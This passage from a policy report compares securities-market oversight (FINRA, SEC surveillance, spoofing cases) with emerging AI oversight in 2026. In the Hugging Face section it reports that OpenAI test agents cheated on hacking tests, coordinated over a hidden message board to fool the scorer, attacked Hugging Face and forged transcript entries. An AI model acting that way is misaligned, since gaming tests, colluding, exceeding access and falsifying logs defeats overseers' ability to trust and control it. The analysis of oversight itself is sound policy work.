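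A fine would probably take much longer. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, in December 2023 against X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Uuk also describes an open letter from researchers and campaign groups urging the EU to use every enforcement step, up to and including fines and removal from the market. The signatories warned that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to verify. The CFTC's supporters had made a similar argument for seeing the code behind a trading firm's explanation.

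### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The companies may have a good defence. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, as quoted by Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Recital 25*, in the Act's introductory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exemption to research aimed at a commercial product. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as one the company had put into service.

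A Commission official, speaking anonymously, took the opposite view, saying that the Commission would not police the testing phase but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, has customers in the EU. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

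Another possible route is the exemption's exclusion of testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. That wording suits a company that deliberately tries out a product on the public, but the companies here meant their tests to stay in a closed environment, so it fits them poorly.

On the text alone, Scannell has the better case about unreleased models. The Commission has a stronger argument if it focuses on the companies' risk management. Both companies sell other advanced models in the EU and must have adequate security and risk assessments for them. An escape is relevant evidence of how well the companies' safeguards work. This focus also makes the information requests much easier to defend than a fine for the escape. If a court sides with the companies on the exemption, the EU will have strong powers over released models but much weaker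 ones during development, when some of the most serious incidents have happened.

### Voluntary access, state reports and the Federal Trade Commission

AISI has no legal right to test a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the large developers had not yet given it access before release, despite public promises a few months earlier. Cooperation has improved much since then. For its Zero Energy test, AISI ran OpenAI's two most capable models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do, but OpenAI could refuse such access next time.

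CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, under its original name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, which is one reason it could publish assessments of Chinese systems such as GLM-5.2.

California and New York rely on developers to report to them. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027,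 New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

What companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may meet neither condition, in which case the state would have to learn about the break-in from the victim or the press.

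The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a much older power. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can issue civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas of a kind for documents, written answers and testimony. It sent one to OpenAI in July 2023. In 2026 the FTC confirmed a broader investigation of AI companies, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarized. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives.

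The FTC could demand information from AI companies without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But it has to connect its questions to possible harm or deception of consumers, and a company can ask it to narrow a demand and then resist in court. The FTC can use these demands to obtain a company's test results, though a demand for documents does not clearly entitle it to run new tests on the company's model.

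| Body | What it can compel | What it must ask for |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Reports, records and examinations of registered firms; documents and testimony from others by subpoena | Cooperation from unregistered people before it opens a formal investigation |
| CFTC | Required records from registered firms; source code by subpoena | Old versions of code, which firms need not keep |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Information, model access, source code, weights, risk reduction and recall | Possibly, access to models still in testing |
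| AISI | Nothing from developers | Unreleased models, internal documents and tests without safeguards |
| CAISSI | Nothing from developers | The same, except for models anyone can download |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Access to test a model |
| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports and a share of the office's costs | Access to test a model |
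| FTC | Documents, answers and testimony about possible unfair or deceptive practices | Probably, access to run its own tests |

### Power without skill, and skill without power

The SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff is a strong counterexample to the view, common among people who want tougher AI regulation, that formal power matters most. Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money and inventing the trades behind their supposed returns. The SEC could examine his brokerage at any time and could subpoena him and the firms he claimed to trade with. It received six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but did not uncover the fraud.

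The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had assigned inexperienced staff to investigate Bernard Madoff, and that they never took the basic step of checking with an independent party whether his trades existed. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that keeps records of share ownership. He expected them to call the clearing house and discover the fraud within days, but they did not follow up. The SEC already had every legal power it needed, so extra powers would not have helped.

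By contrast, AISI's staff had the skill to show that OpenAI's models could take over AISI's hardest network, but AISI could then only publish the result and advise. It cannot order OpenAI to restrict a model, fix a safeguard or provide the next version for testing.

Expertise seems to matter more than legal powers while companies cooperate. AISI has published far more about what advanced models can do than the EU AI Office has, even though the Office can demand much deeper access. The Office has only about 70 people to oversee these models, and by early December the Commission had gone no further than sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing a model from each company in September, Cornelißen reported, so the EU has some other technical staff to draw on.

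Legal power matters more when a company has something to hide or loses interest in helping. Even an unused power has an effect, because a developer that knows the Commission can demand its weights has good reason to answer a simpler question properly. The UK could give AISI a legal right to test advanced models before release and leave the rest of its work as it is. This would make little difference to companies that already cooperate, and AISI would no longer lose access because a company changed its mind.

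## Work done by industry-funded bodies and outside evaluators

The SEC leaves most of the daily monitoring of US stock markets to FINRA and the exchanges, which the industry funds. Each must enforce the securities laws, the SEC's rules and its own rules against its members, as the SEC explained in its April 2026 concept release. Brokers and exchanges must also control their own systems, so the SEC's job is partly to oversee checks that others carry out. AI developers have also begun to let outsiders investigate them, but only by invitation. Congress and the White House are considering several ways to make such checks compulsory, including an AI version of FINRA.

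### From order records to discipline at FINRA

FINRA watches its members' trading and the trading on exchanges that have hired it to do so. It now takes much of its data from the CAT. Software searches the records for the patterns that particular kinds of misconduct would leave. By 2018 FINRA was using machine learning and other methods to look for more than 300 kinds of potential problem, according to Route Fifty's *Tech keeps FINRA on top of the market* (2018).

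A match produces a surveillance alert, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as company news. If there is no obvious one, FINRA can make the broker hand over records and answer questions. A serious matter goes to FINRA's enforcement staff, who can settle it or bring it before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a broker. But FINRA has no authority over a hedge fund or a private trader abroad, so it refers those cases to the SEC, which can pursue people who are not brokers.

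The volume of data makes this expensive. FINRA (2018) reported an average of 57.9 billion records a day for the first half of that year, 62% more than in 2017. The average for the whole year was 66.7 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Delivered 'Unprecedented' Processing Volume in 2018* (2019). On 11 October 2018, during a sharp fall in share prices, FINRA received 135 billion records, according to its update on that month's trading (FINRA, 2018). If FINRA had owned enough computers to process that day's records, about half of them would have been idle on an average day.

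Before moving to Amazon's cloud, FINRA processed over 30 billion transactions a day in its own data warehouses. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said it had "exhausted those in terms of their scale and capacity" (WatersTechnology, *FINRA Begins Migration of Market Surveillance Apps to Amazon Cloud*). The move looks sound in hindsight. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took in an average of about 611 billion events per trading day in 2024, roughly nine times FINRA's 2018 average, although much of the difference is probably due to options quotes.

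FINRA has used machine learning to find spoofing and layering, in which a trader places several misleading orders at different prices. Randich wanted the software to handle the easier cases so that analysts could concentrate on complex ones, according to WatersTechnology's *Finra to Expand Use of Machine Learning for Market Surveillance*. This division of labour is sensible, but FINRA still needs people to look for new kinds of misconduct, because software trained on past cases will be best at finding similar ones.

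FINRA's 3,812 budgeted posts and $367 million technology budget cover broker examinations, licensing and other work as well as surveillance, so surveillance alone costs less. FINRA uses generative AI tools throughout the organization and now requires its regulatory staff to pass the same qualification exams as the people they regulate (FINRA, 2026). The exams should help staff understand brokers' business, though not necessarily their software.

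### What lets the SEC delegate

Industry groups often write codes of conduct that members can ignore or escape by resigning. Brokers that deal with the public can't leave FINRA so easily, because federal law requires almost all of them to join. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

FINRA's power over brokers is tolerable only because the SEC oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules after a public comment period, and it can add to or delete existing rules. SEC examiners can inspect FINRA. A broker that loses before a FINRA panel can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

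The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the SEC's role a public backstop. The SEC can fill that role only if its staff understand what FINRA is doing. In 2012 GAO reported that the SEC had regularly examined FINRA's regulatory programmes but had done little or no checking of its governance and executive pay. The SEC agreed to adopt a more systematic, risk-based way of choosing what to examine.

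### Conflicts of interest and the constitutional challenge

The worst documented failure of this system happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Quoting in quarters instead kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to investigate properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association settled and agreed to spend another $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years.

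It also separated its regulatory work from the running of the market. According to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But the industry governors still have a lot of influence. The board's chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial. "I'm a firm believer in the self-regulatory organization model," he told FINRA's annual conference, FINRA (2026) reported in May. His job gives him useful knowledge of the business and an obvious interest in how FINRA regulates it.

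Other critics object that the public can't see enough of what FINRA does. It is a private body, so people can't request its records under the federal freedom of information law. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the magazine had called such organizations an "administrative state inside the administrative state" a year earlier, but argues that the model may suit AI because federal agencies make rules too slowly.

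FINRA's private status has also led to a constitutional challenge. In 2023 FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through an expedited process. Alpine argued that Congress cannot let a private body use government power without close government supervision. FINRA replied that it was a private organization whose work the SEC supervised, and the federal government joined the case to defend the arrangement. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, finding that Alpine would probably win on that point. The court allowed FINRA to hold its hearing.

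This ruling left most of FINRA's work intact, but it matters to anyone setting up a similar body. An appeal to the SEC does little to help a broker that has already gone out of business. An AI company could likewise complain that an appeal came too late if a private body had already kept its main model off the market for six months.

### Controls inside brokers and exchanges

Surveillance usually finds misconduct after it has happened. Stopping a faulty program while it is trading requires checking each order before it reaches the market, which only the broker or the exchange can do.

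Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. The SEC banned this in its Market Access Rule, adopted six months after the Flash Crash. The broker's software must now reject any order that would take a client over its credit limit or the broker over its own capital limit. For example, if a client with a $10 million limit already has $9.8 million of purchases and open orders, the software should refuse a new order for $300,000. It must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The broker has to control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply with the rule.

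However, the broker also chooses the limits, and a limit of $1 billion for every client would almost never take effect. A limit also has to be connected to the software that sends orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to that software, and it kept trading after going far past $2 million.

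Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which the SEC adopted in November 2014, covers the market's shared systems. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses, the larger alternative trading systems and FINRA. These organizations must test their systems, review them every year and keep backups. They must tell the SEC immediately about a significant failure or break-in and send a written notice within 24 hours, but can report minor events quarterly. The rule does not cover most brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest ones, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so a firm like Knight would still not have to send these notices.

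An examiner needs more than the firm's written policy to know whether such controls work. The most useful records are the actual limits, the firm's normal trading for comparison, and a log of every time someone raised or bypassed a limit. The examiner should also ask to see a test in which staff send an order that the system ought to reject. Incident reports are harder to check, because a firm that reports nothing may have excellent systems or may not be looking for problems. Comparing similar firms helps identify those that report suspiciously few problems.

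### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all download software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users apart. A test of the agents' isolation might have exposed this serious gap.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests in which an agent has to use a given software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents' downloads in a shared store.

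On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders with the text in their names. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they divided up the work of fooling it. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

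Some agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small and obvious experiments, but they suggest that logs may be an unreliable way to oversee AI agents. Securities regulators can check a trader's account of an order against the exchange's record, which the order itself doesn't alter.

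### What METR could see

OpenAI granted METR access, and the two sides agreed its scope on 29 July. Three researchers, one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR received most of the transcripts on its later visits, after the first two days. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

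METR published its report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The official account of the Flash Crash took 147 days. METR had an easier start because one company held most of the records, much as the CFTC had the E-mini's records from a single exchange. It also answered narrower questions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the plans to fix the problem, and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

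METR could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and that the main model was an internal prototype never intended for release.

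The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The model's analyses contained mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under review. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Wijk and colleagues disclose all this, which makes their report more credible, but a second team using a different developer's model would have been a better safeguard.

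METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Its dependence on future invitations is more troubling. The researchers wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from letting outsiders in had affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A broker can't decide whether FINRA's examiners come back, although the examiners may have other reasons to be lenient.

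### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR's second large investigation of the year was less satisfactory for readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

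Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This may well be true, since a description of which research methods work best would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions leave outsiders little means of checking METR's conclusion. A sceptical reader of the Hugging Face report can at least follow the argument from the messages and transcripts.

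A public body could read an evaluator's full report without publishing it, as SEC examiners routinely do with trading firms' secrets, and then check whether the published version was fair. Unlike the European Commission, CAISSI can't demand such documents.

### An AI version of FINRA

The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a board of independent technical experts that would review advanced models under federal oversight, with industry paying for the staff and computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. It was still unclear how the administration would fund its version or what tests it would require, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, described the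 idea as a middle option between leaving the market alone and direct government control.

Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, gives the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A department built from CAISSI would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. Staff would examine developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests before deployment. Developers could appeal to the board, then the government supervisor, then a federal court.

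The main attraction of a self-regulatory organization is pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, several times the most an SEC data scientist can earn. He argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all the freedoms of a self-regulatory organization, including higher pay, industry funding and faster rulemaking. That is true, but the SEC already has its own pay scale and hiring exceptions, and New York will charge developers for its new AI office. A government could give a public regulator many of these freedoms without creating a private one.

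Thomas also argues that a private board would be harder for politicians to control, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent federal agencies at will. This is a better reason to prefer one, given how quickly CAISSI has lost directors. But the supervisor would remain under the president and could veto candidates for the board.

Because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of them can dominate it. An AI body might have ten members, and two or three of them would have most of the relevant expertise. Thomas hopes to reduce their influence by charging companies that supply computing power instead of developers. But the money would still come largely from companies with an interest in the outcome, because the largest suppliers include Google, which is a developer, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested heavily in developers.

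### Licensed verifiers, evaluators inside labs and government boards

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on several competing private organizations to check AI developers. An under secretary of commerce would license and oversee independent verification organizations, which would assess very large developers, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, and large ones would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

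If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Company auditors have the same problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would have GAO report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of AI developers. Annual reports are useful but slow. A stronger protection would be for the Commerce Department to assign a verifier to each developer and replace it every few years.

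*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) already counts a model that evades its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements for containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the labs, along with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. US bank regulators have long kept resident examiners at the largest banks. The arrangement suits AI well, because a resident evaluator can ask for more transcripts as soon as the first set looks incomplete. METR could do this only by returning twice. People who work beside a company's staff for years may come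 to share its assumptions, but a public employer and regular rotation between labs would reduce this risk.

Democratic Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim prefer a government body. Their September 2026 bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before release. The senators tried to force a Senate vote on it, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

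Warner had introduced a separate bill in July that shows how such a duty might work. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A full year at that minimum would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue less than 0.4% of its revenue, so some companies might treat it as a fee. The bill defines covered models by their ability to do dangerous tasks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This is better than a fixed computing threshold, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

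| Arrangement | Who pays | Can a developer refuse access? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation by invitation, as METR did at OpenAI | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | Yes | Nobody with legal power |
| FINRA-like body, in Thomas's design | Suppliers of computing power, through a levy | No | A government supervisor and the courts |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer under review | No, if it is very large | The Commerce Department, with yearly GAO reports |
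| Evaluators inside labs | Depends on who employs them | No, if the law requires entry | Depends on who employs them |
| AI safety board in the Schatz-Warner bill | Probably taxpayers | No, for models it wants to release | Congress and the Commerce Department |

Both Senate bills tie their main duty to a model's release. The prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Resident evaluators would have had the best chance of noticing the message board, if their job covered experiments as well as finished models. Thomas's examiners would also look at training and internal use, but they might have arrived weeks later.

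A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. METR's experience supports making audits compulsory. Independence will be harder to achieve, because there are few skilled evaluators and most need good relations with the developers they would audit.

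Having resident evaluators send their full reports to a public body looks the most promising. It would let people see experiments before release and give someone outside the company the evidence behind redacted reports. But the public body would need enough staff to challenge the evaluators' findings, and CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for only ten engineers at the salary Thomas suggests.

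## How a surveillance alert becomes an enforcement case

Surveillance software can flag suspicious trading much faster than a regulator can investigate it. To bring a trading case, staff define a pattern, search order data for it and rank the resulting alerts. They then identify the trader, rule out innocent explanations, and obtain messages and testimony. Finally, they decide what they can prove, and settle or go to court. Staff drop most suspects during this process, usually because the suspects did nothing wrong.

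### A simple spoofing detector

Suppose a trader wants to buy 50 futures contracts cheaply. The trader places a buy order for them just below the market price, then places sell orders for 2,000 contracts a little above the market price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. One of them sells the trader the 50 contracts, and the trader cancels the sell orders.

A simple rule for finding this pattern might look like the one below. The thresholds are invented.

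```
For each account, contract and trading day:
    Look at every moment when a small order from the account trades.
    Count a suspicious episode if, on the other side of the order book,
        the account had orders at least 10 times as large,
        those orders were at least 20% of the visible quantity, and
        the account cancelled at least 90% of them within 5 seconds.
    Raise an alert if the account has 5 or more episodes that day.
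    Rank alerts by number of episodes, then by profit on the small trades.
```

This rule would probably have missed much of what Navinder Sarao, a London trader, was accused of. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his software placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash. Whenever the market moved, the software repriced the orders to keep them at least three or four price levels from the best offer, where other traders could see them but the orders were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the crash, the software allegedly ran for more than two hours without a break, so a detector triggered by quick cancellations might have found nothing.

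A better rule for his pattern would flag large orders that keep moving to stay a fixed distance from the best price and rarely trade. But some market makers also keep their quotes a fixed distance from the market, so the new rule would create new false alerts. Traders who learn the thresholds can also stay just below them, for example by keeping large orders at nine times the size of the small one.

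### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts if misconduct is rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 account-days, each covering one account's trading on one day, misconduct occurs on 0.1%, or 1,000. The detector catches 95% of those, giving 950 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, adding 9,990 false alerts. Only about 9% of the 10,940 alerts are correct.

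| Invented detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Cutting the rate of wrong flags to a tenth of its original level makes almost half the alerts correct, while catching nearly all the misconduct hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct. Programmers therefore help investigators more by improving how well the software recognizes innocent trading than by making it more sensitive.

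If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 10,940 alerts, the first review takes about 1,820 hours, roughly one person's working year. To keep up, the regulator needs about 11 analysts if the alerts arrive over a month and nearly 230 if they all arrive in one day.

The next stage takes more time. Suppose the first look clears nine tenths of the false alerts and dismisses none of the true ones. That leaves 1,949 matters, about half of them innocent. At two days each, they would take one person around 17 years, before anybody has requested an e-mail or questioned a witness. A regulator with staff for 50 full investigations has to drop most of the real misconduct it has found, so ranking cases matters as much as detecting them. It also needs far more people to review alerts than to write the software, and reviewers must understand trading well enough to dismiss an alert with confidence.

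Real alerts can need follow-up less often than these invented ones. Australia's regulator reported that only about one in 150 alerts from its old surveillance system had needed further consideration.

False alerts also tend to come in groups, because a market maker whose normal strategy looks like spoofing will trigger the detector every day. Once analysts understand that strategy, they can save a lot of work by dismissing its alerts together. But they may keep dismissing the alerts after the firm, or one trader inside it, has started to cheat.

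### From an account to a person's intent

When an alert flags an account, the exchange or the broker can name its owner. But a large firm may run a dozen traders and several algorithms through one account, so investigators need the firm's own records to find out who placed the orders or set up the software.

Investigators also have to test innocent explanations. A trader may cancel a large order because of news, because a related price moved, or because another order has already met the same need. Investigators can check what the trader did whenever the market moved towards the large orders. Repeatedly cancelling or moving them suggests spoofing, since a trader who wanted them filled would often leave them in place. They can also compare days when the trader had a small order on the other side with days when there was none. If the large orders appear only alongside the small ones, they are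 unlikely to have had a separate purpose.

The US ban on spoofing in futures applies only if the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. Canceling because of a change of mind is legal, even a second later. Order data can support an inference about intent, especially if the same pattern repeats hundreds of times, but messages are more persuasive. Bain noted that regulators had traditionally relied on e-mails, instant messages and recorded calls, and that there were few precedents for using computer code to prove misconduct.

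The SEC's case against Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, used both trading data and messages. The SEC (2014) called it the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. Athena traded in Nasdaq's closing auction, which sets each share's official closing price. When buy orders for the close outnumbered sell orders, Athena would offer to sell shares in the auction and buy them on the ordinary market before it began. In the last two seconds before the auction, an algorithm Athena called Gravy bought aggressively to push up the price at which the firm was about to sell.

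From June to December 2009, Athena accounted for over 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the seconds before the close. That share alone would not prove manipulation, because a firm that has promised to sell shares in the closing auction has a legitimate reason to finish buying them beforehand. But Athena's staff wrote in e-mails about "owning the game", and the SEC concluded that they knew how their trades moved the price. Athena paid $1 million in October 2014, nearly five years after the trading stopped, without admitting or denying the findings.

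Most enforcement cases that start with a surveillance alert end in a settlement. Settling saves the regulator years of work and spares the firm the risk of a worse result, but it means no judge decides whether the regulator's legal theory was right. A civil regulator generally has to show only that its account is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed in a criminal case.

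### Knight Capital and cases about controls

The SEC charged Knight Capital under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, so it did not have to show that anyone at the firm meant to disrupt the market. The penalty came less than 15 months after the failure. The SEC (2013) said that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a control would have found that the router was sending out millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders. Knight's chief executive had also not certified that the firm's controls complied with the rule, and investigators could confirm this by reading one document.

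Knight reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing those it had and confirming that they worked as intended. It paid little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight might therefore have complied with a rule that only required firms to carry out a review.

The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the failure. The SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls, which probably did more for other investors than the fine.

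### How the cases began

The authorities found Sarao with outside help. An anonymous whistleblower, represented by the law firm Hagens Berman, spent hundreds of hours on trading data and other information, then took an analysis to the CFTC. The firm had an interest in stressing its client's role, because the CFTC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties. But a news report of the arrest, preserved in News Sniffer's *Trader Arrested in Manipulation That Contributed to 2010 'Flash Crash'*, also described the government finding Sarao after a whistleblower came forward.

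Sarao's trading had drawn attention earlier. Michael Greenberger, a former CFTC official, told the public radio station WFDD that on the day of the Flash Crash, the exchange sent Sarao a letter complaining about his trading. Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex said the trading was one of the first things his firm noticed, and that he was shocked the CFTC had not seen it. The CFTC had all the E-mini data within weeks. But Congress did not outlaw spoofing by name until after the crash, and investigators looking for the cause of one afternoon's fall had less reason to search for a trader who did the same thing on hundreds of days.

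The authorities charged Sarao in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash. The CFTC alleged that he used his layering software on over 400 trading days and made more than $40 million in total from the E-mini. *A Machiavellian mastermind or a naïve kid?*, in City AM, reports that he sent a developer a blueprint for the software, which is unusually direct evidence of what he wanted it to do. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 and promised to cooperate, according to Themis Trading. A US court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea did not resolve whether he helped cause the Flash Crash, which Aldrich and colleagues doubted.

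In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay a record $920 million for placing hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years (CFTC, 2020). The total consisted of about $436 million in penalties, $312 million in compensation for victims and $172 million in surrendered profits. The bank admitted wrongdoing by 15 traders, according to *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case* (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020). Prosecutors deferred a wire fraud charge on condition that the bank kept to the agreement.

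The JPMorgan case concerned both intent and controls. According to JD Supra, the CFTC and the exchanges had asked the bank about its trading many times, and one of its own traders had reported suspicious conduct, but the bank failed to investigate and stop it. Two traders had already settled spoofing charges and agreed to cooperate, according to Markets Media. Cooperating traders can explain what an order was for with more certainty than investigators can infer from any amount of order data.

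| Case | How it began | What the authority had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Public failure | Inadequate controls | $12 million |
| Athena Capital, 2014 | Not public | Intent to manipulate closing prices | $1 million |
| Navinder Sarao, 2015 | Outsider's analysis | Intent to cancel orders and move prices | Guilty plea; about $38.6 million |
| JPMorgan, 2020 | No single trigger made public | Traders' intent and weak supervision | $920 million |
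| Jane Street, 2025 | Press reports of a lawsuit | Manipulation of a share index | No final finding as of October 2026 |

Regulators' own software is not known to have found the suspect in any of these five cases, though the SEC has not said what first drew its attention to Athena. Such software has found suspects in other cases, as when SEC staff used the Consolidated Audit Trail to uncover the insider trading they charged in December 2022. Five famous cases are a poor sample, but they suggest that regulators should make it easy for outsiders to submit an analysis and have staff who can check it quickly.

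### India's case against Jane Street

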